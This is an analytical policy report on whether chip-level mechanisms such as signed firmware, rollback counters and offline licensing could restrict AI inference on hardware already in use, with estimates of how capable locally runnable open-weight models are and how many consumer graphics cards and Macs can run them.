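# Whether hardware controls can restrict AI inference on chips already in use

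## What would it mean to restrict AI inference through hardware?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Restricting it through hardware means using the chip itself, or the low-level software that starts the chip, to control who may run a model, which models they may run, or how much they may run them. Governments already limit who may buy the most powerful AI chips. Limiting what a chip does after it is sold is a different and much less settled problem.

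A model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Training the leading models takes a huge number of chips working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Inference uses the trained model without changing its parameters. The model takes in a prompt as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), calculates a likely next token, adds it to the string and repeats. Answering one person's question takes far less computation than training and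 doesn't need a giant cluster.

Most people use AI models through a website, and the company behind it runs the model in a data centre, where it can turn a customer away or keep a log. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them without going through a company. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a government that wants to influence how they are used has few ways to do so. Hardware looks attractive as a means of control because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy around the world.

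They call these tools hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions embedded in AI hardware that serve a policy goal, such as openness about what developers are doing or keeping dangerous systems from spreading. They write that some mechanisms may need only a change to firmware or drivers, rather than a new chip, if the existing chip has the right security features. Whether such mechanisms could work on chips already in use therefore depends heavily on whether those chips have these features.

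### The layers between a user and a chip

When someone runs an open-weight model on a gaming PC, the top layer of software is the application, which loads the parameters and turns the prompt into tokens. The user chooses the application, and many such applications are open source, so a competent programmer can delete any check added to them.

The driver sits below the application and is the software through which the operating system sends work to the graphics chip. The chip's manufacturer writes the driver, but the owner decides which version to install. Nvidia's licence for its consumer driver forbids use in data centres, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). This restriction is only contractual, and O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming cards in bulk and wired them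 together for AI training anyway.

The next layer is firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its basic functions. The manufacturer writes it and, on modern chips, usually signs it, so the owner can install or ignore official updates but can't easily substitute a home-made version. The bottom layer is the silicon, the circuits themselves, which not even the manufacturer can redesign after the chip leaves the factory. Engineers treat this layer as the foundation for everything above it; ACM Queue cites the tenet that "trust starts in silicon".

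A restriction at a lower layer is harder for the chip's owner to get around, but also harder for anyone to add later. Firmware is the middle case for a chip already sold, because the manufacturer can still change it and the owner mostly can't.

### Keys, boot checks and counters

A digital signature keeps the owner from modifying the firmware. The manufacturer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware file. The chip holds a matching public key, which it can use to check that a signature matches a file but not to create a new signature. Changing even one character of the file makes its signature invalid.

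Secure boot applies this check at start-up. Before the chip runs any firmware, a small program built in at the factory verifies the signature, and firmware that fails the check does not run. Nvidia's H100 works this way, using keys fused into the chip at manufacture, according to a report by the research organisation RAND cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Apple's phones and laptops have a comparable component, the Secure Enclave. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says the Secure Enclave ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device.

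A signature proves who made a piece of firmware but not that it is recent, so an owner who disliked a new restriction could reinstall an older, validly signed version without it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the chip that can only increase. Each firmware version carries a number, and the chip rejects any version whose number is below the counter. If a chip lacks such a counter, or the manufacturer never advanced it, the owner can still install the old firmware.

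The last piece is device identity, which gives each chip a unique private key. O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to measure use in which the owner or manufacturer would share the chip's public key in advance and the chip would sign its measurements with the private key. An outsider could then confirm that the measurements came from that chip. Unique keys also let a regulator issue a licence that works on only one chip, and they underlie remote attestation, in which a device proves to someone else what hardware and software it is running.

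Whoever holds the signing key decides what the firmware does, so a government that wants a restriction in Nvidia's or Apple's firmware needs the company to sign it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the think tank CNAS's main report on the subject, warns that manufacturers don't typically design the commercial versions of these protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A chip's owner has that access, though seldom the resources.

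### Four meanings of "restrict"

Restricting AI through chips can mean different things, and a mechanism that achieves one may be useless for another.

The bluntest restriction is to **block all inference on a device**. Offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, can do this. Ansari describes a version from the RAND report in which a graphics chip drops to 1% of its performance when the licence runs out. This kind of block doesn't depend on what the chip is computing, so it also affects everything else the owner uses the chip for, such as gaming.

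Hardware controls could instead **cap the amount** of computation. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that expire after a set quantity of computation, when the owner has to obtain another. A different kind of cap limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. It is aimed at big clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues present it as a way to limit risky training "while maintaining functionality for smaller-scale training and inference". Caps make sense if the worry is scale, such as a company serving a forbidden model to millions of customers. They do little to stop a person who wants one dangerous answer, because a harmful answer uses no more of the allowance than a harmless one of the same length.

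Many people probably imagine a rule that only approved models may run, or that only approved users may run them. The familiar comparison is the iPhone, whose hardware mechanisms, CNAS notes, prevent the installation of unauthorised applications. Doing the same for AI is much harder. Somebody has to keep the list of approved models, and the device has to distinguish approved models from unapproved ones, and both from a video game, although all three reach the chip as arithmetic.

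The mildest aim is to **make unapproved use detectable** without interfering with the chip's operation. CNAS distinguishes "verification", where a user proves something about what a chip is doing, from "operating licences", which can stop the chip. For example, the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, defends a proposal for chips to confirm their approximate location, arguing that this is not a kill switch because the software could not slow down or disable anything. Somebody then has to act on what is detected. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on how such mechanisms could support international agreements, notes that verification without enforcement generally relies on the threat of some non-technical punishment, which requires knowing who owns which chip. Keeping a register of owners is manageable for a few hundred data centres but would be much harder for every gaming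 PC.

Even detecting inference would have little hardware support, because current commercial graphics chips lack trustworthy or tamper-evident ways to monitor their use, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

### Three groups of hardware

**Data-centre accelerators**, such as Nvidia's H100, are chips built for AI and scientific computing. They are expensive and rare. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end ones made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a relatively small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in a limited number of large data centres, and export rules already require those companies to keep records. The category also includes older accelerators, including those that data centres have resold.

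**Consumer graphics cards**, the gaming cards in ordinary PCs, are good at AI because games and neural networks use similar arithmetic. IAPS estimates that a high-end card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and delivers three to six times more theoretical performance for the money. In practice, the cards are held back by slower memory, and IAPS expected data-centre chips to be about three times faster at training large models in 2025. Still, it cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards with upgraded memory for AI. Manufacturers prefer to keep the gaming and data-centre markets separate, and IAPS notes that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards.

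**Computers with unified memory**, such as Apple's recent Macs, have one pool of memory that the main processor and the graphics unit share. A desktop Mac with plenty of memory can therefore hold a model too big for the graphics card in a typical gaming PC, which has its own memory and runs a model well only if the model fits there. Apple also has more technical power over a Mac than Nvidia has over a gaming PC, because Apple designs the chip, signs the firmware and writes the operating system, while Nvidia supplies one component of a PC whose other parts and operating system come from other companies.

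### Where the proposals came from

The current proposals grew out of US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. The controls covered chips that can both train and run models, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But the reasoning in the tightened rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is largely about training.

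Consumer hardware faced lighter restrictions. The main control did not cover chips that scored below 4,800 on BIS's measure of processing performance and were not designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters could still send more powerful consumer chips to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first and the agency did not object within 25 days.

In the same document, BIS asked the public whether a technical feature could stop a controlled chip from helping to train large, potentially dangerous models, so that the agency could exempt the chip from the rule. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI accelerators that exchange data freely with each other but communicate with anything outside the group at no more than one gigabyte per second, at least in one direction. BIS wrote that this would hold back large training runs "while allowing AI training capabilities at a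 small or medium scale".

Although the design BIS sketched would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, it would work very well for running one on a large scale. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a gigabyte per second is enough for about 250 million tokens per second, far more than 256 chips could plausibly produce from a large model.

Two reports took up the idea in January 2024. The subtitle of RAND's report, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues, nearly repeats the heading of the agency's question (see Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*). The report developed two mechanisms for US-designed high-performance chips: the sealed group, which it calls a "fixed set", and offline licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which CNAS published with IAPS, proposed a hardened security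 module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where a licence applied, the chip held a current one.

The CNAS report proposed putting its mechanisms "primarily" on the data-centre chips that export controls already covered. It said "limited mechanisms" on consumer cards might be useful if those cards came under export control in future, but a footnote described a preferable alternative, in which manufacturers would make consumer and data-centre designs more distinct so that even these limited mechanisms could be avoided.

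Later work mostly kept to that aim. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware mechanisms should target frontier development, because new dangerous capabilities appear there first and only a handful of companies do it. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, backers of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips, stress that it concerns data-centre chips. The export rules have since loosened in one respect. In January 2026, BIS formalised a decision to permit sales of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, to China, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records.

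*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the fullest argument for exempting consumer graphics cards from hardware controls. It argues that states and large companies could not use these cards at scale without inspectors or intelligence agencies noticing. Malicious individuals could use them, including for inference, but would pose little threat because they would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models. If this proved wrong, restricting new cards would hardly help, because recalling those already sold would likely be impractical.

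The middle step is the weak one because it assumes that developers guard powerful weights, and the developer of an open-weight model has released them to everyone. If such a model is capable enough to worry a government, only the last step of the argument remains, and relying on it comes close to accepting that hardware controls arrive too late. The best-developed proposals are for new data-centre chips and were shaped by concern about large training runs, while the use in question is inference with downloaded models, much of it on hardware sold without any such control. The question is whether a mechanism of this kind can still block, cap, filter or even reveal that use, and on which of the devices people already own.

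## How much hardware does a capable model need to run?

A good laptop or a single gaming card can now run a useful AI model. Whether a device can run a given model depends mostly on how much memory the device has and how fast the chip can read that memory. Raw computing power, which export rules are mostly based on, matters much less when only one person is using the model.

### Memory

The device has to keep all of the model's parameters within quick reach of the chip. Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 27 billion of them fills 54 GB. Quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks this:

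memory in GB ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 GB. Real files are a little larger because the tools that make them keep the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a user's article on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, gives 15 GB for Qwen3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026), the software developer Willison describes running a 17 GB build of its successor, which came out in August 2026.

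Storing a model in fewer bits makes it somewhat less accurate. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and Together AI, tested eight open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each step. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits, where it takes up 7 GB of memory. The much smaller Qwen3-4B takes up 8 GB at 16 bits and scored slightly lower, at 48.5%. Someone short of memory therefore usually does best with a bigger model in fewer bits, up to a point. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), a set of tests on a home Mac, describes the effect of going down to 1 bit as "brain damage".

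Besides the parameters, the software keeps in memory intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache grows with the length of the text. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, or about 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens adds 3.3 GB, and one of 64,000 tokens adds 21 GB. Many newer designs store less, but a long document can still make a device run out of memory even if it holds the parameters comfortably.

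### Speed

To produce one token, the chip has to read from memory every parameter that the token uses. The amount of data it can read per second, its memory bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M4 Max, a chip from late 2024, can read 546 GB per second from memory. With the 15 GB model, it can produce at most about 36 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Running continuously at that rate, it would produce about 3 million tokens a day, or more than two million words. TerminalBytes recorded 64 watts for the graphics unit of a Mac Studio at full load, or about 1.5 kilowatt-hours a day, which is too little for electricity bills to reveal home inference.

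The arithmetic is light by comparison. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token, or about 2 trillion per second at 36 tokens per second. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the AI unit in an iPhone 16 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, at 1,000 trillion. A chip serving one person spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. BIS's measure of processing performance counts arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a model for one person.

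A chip's arithmetic speed matters more when it can work on many tokens at once. The chip processes a prompt's tokens together, so it reads the parameters far fewer times than if it handled them one by one. A 10,000-token prompt requires about 540 trillion operations from the 27-billion-parameter model, which can take a weak chip a while. Data-centre chips serve many customers in the same way, reading the parameters once and applying them to dozens of conversations. On Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre chip, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 queries at a time cut the energy per query for an 8-billion-parameter model from 6,449 joules to 548.

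A home user with one conversation gets none of this benefit, but someone running several agents at once on the same computer gets some. The limit of 3 million tokens a day therefore applies to one stream of text, and the device as a whole can exceed it if it has enough memory for the extra caches. Software can also have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

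In practice, a single stream tends to run well below the ceiling. When Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model took 21 minutes to produce 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing, or about 20 tokens per second. He was using a DGX Spark and a MacBook Pro with the newer M5 Max chip. If the picture came from the laptop, he got a little over half the ceiling of 36 tokens per second for his 17 GB file. Software is part of the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* cites "severe software and inference engine bottlenecks" in its headline.

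The following ceilings use specifications from Saad-Falcon and colleagues and assume a 15 GB model and one stream of text.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | model does not fit |
| Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation card from the late 2010s | 24 GB | 672 GB/s | 45 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio with M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 36 tokens/s |
| A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 104 tokens/s |
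| H200, a data-centre chip | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 320 tokens/s |

Of these entries, the Quadro poses the greatest difficulty for controlling inference through new hardware. It predates ChatGPT by several years, yet it has enough memory and bandwidth to run a model released in August 2026. Its owner might have trouble finding software that still supports it well. Old chips remain part of the problem as models improve, because better small models make them more useful.

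### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The calculation so far assumes a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes about 40 GB at 4 bits. On the M4 Max, that gives a ceiling of 14 tokens per second, and the Hugging Face article reports 8 to 12 in practice. Until mid-2025, this was about the largest model anyone could comfortably run on a laptop. A larger one might have fit in memory, but it would have been very slow.

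A mixture-of-experts model avoids this problem by using only some of its parameters for each token. Most of the parameters are split into groups, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few groups for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token. The device still needs 63 GB to hold the model, since the next token may need different experts. But the chip reads only about 3 GB per token and performs about 10 billion operations, compared with 140 billion for the dense 70-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face gives a speed of 40 to 60 tokens per second on the M4 Max. The bandwidth formula would allow nearly 200, so overheads that hardly matter for a dense model evidently slow this one considerably.

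A mixture of experts uses more memory in exchange for speed. That suits Apple's computers and others with unified memory, which have a lot of memory of middling speed. Gaming cards have less memory, but it is often faster, so a dense model of around 27 billion parameters suits them better. Dense models also tend to be stronger for their size. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) compares two Qwen 3.6 models, the dense 27B and the 35B-A3B (35 billion parameters, 3 billion active). He recommends the dense one as slower but more powerful, though it made his MacBook very hot.

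A mixture-of-experts model can run on a graphics card too small to hold all its parameters. The rest can sit in the PC's ordinary memory, which is slower, but the delay is bearable because each token uses only a small share of the parameters. *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026), from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site about models that run on home hardware, relays one user's account of running a 38-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a 12 GB card in a PC with 64 GB of ordinary memory. A rule that covered only cards with, say, 24 GB or more would not apply to this machine.

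### Two years on the same laptop

The Hugging Face article also tracks how much better the models that run on roughly the same computer have become. It uses the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale at each of five dates between May 2024 and May 2026. The machine had 128 GB of memory throughout, though its memory bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 GB per second. For each date, the article compares the smartest open-weight model available that fitted into 128 GB at a usable level of quantization and ran at five tokens per second or faster. The scores are from the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis produces by combining a range of benchmarks into one number.

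In May 2024 the best choice was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10. The next two entries were also dense models of about 70 billion parameters, and they scored 16 and 14. By October 2025 the best score had risen to 33, with gpt-oss-120B, and in May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 47. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a mixture of experts with 284 billion parameters, which a volunteer had compressed to 81 GB by storing most of the experts at about two bits per parameter.

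The article has three weaknesses, but they are much too small to explain the rise from 10 to 47. Artificial Analysis tests full-precision models on servers, and the author estimates that a 4-bit copy on a laptop would score one to three points lower, with a slightly bigger loss for the compressed DeepSeek model. The firm also changed the index twice during the period, so the author had to convert all the scores to the version 4.0 scale. Finally, the author misapplied the selection rule at least once, because the March 2025 entry scores lower than the October 2024 entry, although the older model would still have run.

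The article's headline claim, that local intelligence doubles every 10.7 months and so outpaces Moore's law, deserves less trust because a score of 20 on a bundle of tests doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. Its extrapolation to a score of about 75 by May 2027 also deserves less trust.

The runner-up of May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B, matters more for the question of control than the winner, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It scored 46, one point lower, but needs 15 GB of memory instead of 81 GB. Most of the gain therefore didn't require an expensive laptop, since a gaming card with 24 GB of memory would be enough.

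Its August 2026 successor scored higher. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 52, the highest score of 135 open-weight models in its size class. This score is from version 4.1.1 of the index, so the six-point difference isn't a clean measure of progress. The model also used 160 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 43 million for comparable models. At 36 tokens per second, a single stream on the M4 Max would need more than seven weeks to generate that many tokens. The score therefore reflects what the model can do with long reasoning, which is slow on a home device.

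### What share of ordinary questions can a local model answer?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to measure how much everyday use could move from data centres to people's own machines, which an index score doesn't show. They gave about a million queries to more than 20 "local" models, defined as those with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half the queries were real ChatGPT prompts, most of the rest were reasoning questions from science and mathematics, and the remainder were standard benchmark questions. They also measured power use on several kinds of chip and divided accuracy by watts to get the "intelligence per watt" of the paper's title.

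The best single local model, gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3% of these queries correctly, up from 48.7% for the best local model of 2024 and 23.2% for that of 2023. The paper's headline figure is 88.7%, which counts a query as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right. The 71.3% figure is fairer for one person with one model, because a home user can't know in advance which model will get a given query right.

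One study found that intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, and attributed a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. An owner who kept the same chips would therefore still have received most of the improvement, provided the newer models fit in memory.

The standard for the chat prompts was lenient, though. An AI judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a tie as success, so a model could succeed without matching the best closed models. Results were also much worse on harder material: the best local model handled 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. About 16.5% of the reasoning problems were too hard for every size of model the researchers used to grade difficulty. The 2025 local models solved fewer than 5% of these, hardly more than the 2023 models had.

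### How far behind the frontier?

In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

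Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings up to late October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. A rough one can be worked out from the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a February 2026 model that fits on a 24 GB card at 4 bits, scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that level in April 2025, with 147.3, so the lag was at least ten months. The scores' error margins could shift this lag by several months either way.

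The evidence for Qwen 3.8 27B is second-hand. Local Model Watch reproduces figures that a user posted on the discussion site Hacker News, which give the model an ECI score of 153, compared with 152 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Those scores imply a lag of about nine months. The lag could be closer to a year, because Epoch AI's own table from May puts Opus 4.5 level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The 2025 finding of 6 to 12 months still looks about right, though the lag is probably towards the upper end of that range.

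The lag is shorter if open-weight models of any size are included. Epoch AI put it at three months on average in October 2025 and four months in its May 2026 update. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it for individual models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

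But these leading models are far too big for most home computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 1,500 GB of memory, about as much as twelve top-end MacBook Pros have in total. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, or 550 GB at 4 bits. That is slightly more than the 512 GB that Saad-Falcon and colleagues give as the upper end for unified memory. Running such models well takes a server or an unusually expensive workstation.

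| Models | Date of estimate | Lag behind the best closed models | Fits a home device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models for one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months | Yes |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B (from Epoch AI's scores) | February 2026 | about 10 months or more | Yes |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (figures relayed by Local Model Watch) | August 2026 | about 9–12 months | Yes |
| Best open-weight models of any size (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months | Mostly not |
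| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days | No |
| Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days | No |

All of these numbers probably make open models look better than they are, because most of the benchmarks behind them are public and developers can train on them, deliberately or not. *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong by Håvard Tveit Ihle and others, tried to isolate this effect using 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each threshold. The gap was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

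Some of that difference may have other causes. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. A few of the "private" tests had also leaked to closed developers, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, the analysts suspect that the gap is even larger in real work, because all developers train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks. If this bias is as strong for small models as for large ones, or stronger, as Epoch AI suggests, the models people can run at home are probably more than a year behind in practice.

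If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, a government that wants to keep it off home computers has only about a year to get a working control onto devices people already own. It has less time to keep the ability from people with access to a server. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

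### What local models still do badly

People who use small models every day tend to describe them as good assistants for limited jobs. The writer at TerminalBytes lets Qwen3.8 27B summarise news feeds and rename and file scanned documents unsupervised, and calls it the first local model trustworthy enough for "mundane stuff". Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation.

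Users complain about local models when the work is harder. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running Qwen on an expensive workstation card bought by the small software company he founded. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but he still wouldn't trust the model unsupervised. He mainly objects that it falls into infinite loops and makes things up, and he finds both problems worst when he quantizes the model far enough to fit a consumer card. He was writing in June 2026, before Qwen 3.8, but users of the newer model whom Local Model Watch quotes still complain of loops in which it repeats "wait!" One quoted user, who designs radio and signal-processing systems, found open models far behind the best closed ones for the core of the work, and useful mainly for scripts, interfaces and system administration.

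These weaknesses show most in long agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task about 5% of the time. Long tasks also fill the cache, and Hugging Face reports that generation on recent MacBooks slows by 30 to 50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens. Even at the full 36 tokens per second, an agent that has to write a million tokens needs almost eight hours.

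There is little good data on how well home devices handle tasks that require using a terminal or other tools. In a small test that they call a sanity check, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran quantized versions of open models on a Mac with an M4 Max, and the same models on a server with eight H100s. On 80 terminal tasks, the best model, MiniMax-M2.5, succeeded 37.5% of the time on the Mac and 39.7% on the server. On 165 general-assistant tasks that require using tools, it succeeded only 14.2% of the time on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. The Mac took about eleven times as long on both sets of tasks.

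The weaker hardware made the agent much slower but barely less capable. Most failures came from the model itself, which did badly on the server too. When someone publishes a better model of the same size, the Mac's owner can download it without buying anything.

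## How many devices that can run such models are already in use?

Roughly 35 to 65 million consumer devices can probably run a 15 GB model, such as Qwen3.6 27B, at a comfortable speed. Another 100 million or more ordinary PCs could run one slowly. Nobody publishes these numbers, so these are estimates based on shipment figures, a survey of gamers and a few assumptions, some of which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

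### Graphics cards

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, has the most useful figures for cards. It reports in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that 12.5 million graphics add-in boards shipped in the second quarter of 2026. An add-in board is a plug-in card, nearly always for a desktop PC. The count leaves out graphics chips soldered into laptops, integrated graphics on ordinary processors and all of Apple's recent computers, but it includes cheap cards that could never run a large model.

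Peddie also forecasts that 193 million cards will be in use by 2030. Shipments rose 10% from the previous quarter and 6.6% from a year earlier, so between 11 and 12.5 million cards shipped in a typical recent quarter, or about 47 million a year. The 2030 forecast equals about four years of sales at that rate, and the same ratio would put the number in use today at about 190 million. Alternatively, if the forecast decline of 2.5% a year refers to cards in use, there were about 219 million in 2025. I use 200 million as a fair working figure, though it may be low because many cards keep working for longer than four years.

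Most of these cards have too little memory. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, surveys its users' machines every month, and PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* gives the July 2026 results. For the first time, the most common amount of graphics memory was 16 GB, on 25.9% of machines. Another 25.3% had 8 GB, and 4.5% had 2 GB.

PCGamesN took the 16 GB result as a sign that gamers are buying expensive cards. The hardware news site HotHardware doubted this, and its argument is convincing. The most common card on Steam, the RTX 3060, has 12 GB and is in just under 4% of machines. The highest-ranked card that comes with 16 GB, the RTX 5060 Ti, is in 2.4%, and that figure includes the 8 GB version. Eleven different 16 GB cards would each have to be this popular to reach 25.9%.

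HotHardware suspects that many of the 16 GB machines have integrated graphics, which use the PC's ordinary memory, or that Steam sometimes miscounts ordinary memory as graphics memory. Windows typically lets integrated graphics use up to half of a PC's memory, so a laptop with 32 GB of memory and no graphics card could appear in the survey as having 16 GB of graphics memory.

If between a third and a half of the 25.9% are real graphics cards, then 9 to 13% of machines have a 16 GB card. Applying that share to 200 million cards gives 18 to 26 million. Only the most expensive cards have 24 GB or more. If they make up 2 to 4% of the 200 million, they add another 4 to 8 million, for a total of 22 to 34 million cards. Taking the survey at face value would raise the total to about 60 million, which is best treated as an upper limit.

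Applying Steam's percentages to Peddie's cards gives only a rough estimate. Steam's users include laptop owners, whose graphics chips tend to have less memory than desktop cards. The second most common chip in the survey, for example, is a laptop RTX 4060 with 8 GB. Including laptops makes the percentages too low for desktop cards. But people who play games also buy better cards than people who don't, which makes the percentages too high. It isn't clear which error is larger.

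The 16 GB cards are also a borderline case. A 15 GB model leaves about 1 GB for the cache and the display, which is enough for a short conversation at best. The owner would more likely use a slightly smaller copy of the model. At 3.5 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 12 GB but loses some accuracy. Without the 16 GB cards, the estimate is 4 to 8 million.

### Macs

Apple (2026) announced in January that it had more than 2.5 billion active devices, but very few of them can run such models. A 15 GB model doesn't fit in the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro, let alone a watch. Apple doesn't break the total down by device, but it sells about ten times as many phones as computers. In the first quarter of 2026 it shipped 61.5 million iPhones, according to TechInsights' *Apple Q1 2026* (2026), and 6.2 million Macs, according to IDC's estimate in MacRumors' *Apple Mac Shipments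 Grew 9% in Q1 2026, Outpacing Overall PC Market* (2026). Most of the other devices are watches and tablets.

The number of Macs in use is less certain. In 2021 court testimony reported by Digital Trends, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi said the Mac had a tenth as many users as iOS, the iPhone's operating system. There were about a billion iOS devices, which implied around 100 million Macs. The number has grown since then. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* quotes Apple as saying the Mac's installed base had reached another all-time high.

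Perhaps 110 to 130 million Macs with unified memory are in use. Only Macs with Apple's own chips have unified memory, and Apple began switching to those chips nearly six years before June 2026, according to TechInsights' *With macOS 27 Golden Gate, Apple completes its full transition* (2026). TechLila's *Apple Mac Sales Statistics 2026* gives shipments of 23.0 million in 2024 and 25.6 million in 2025. At about 24 million a year, six years of sales come to roughly 145 million. The estimate is lower because some of the early ones still had Intel processors and others have since broken or are no longer used.

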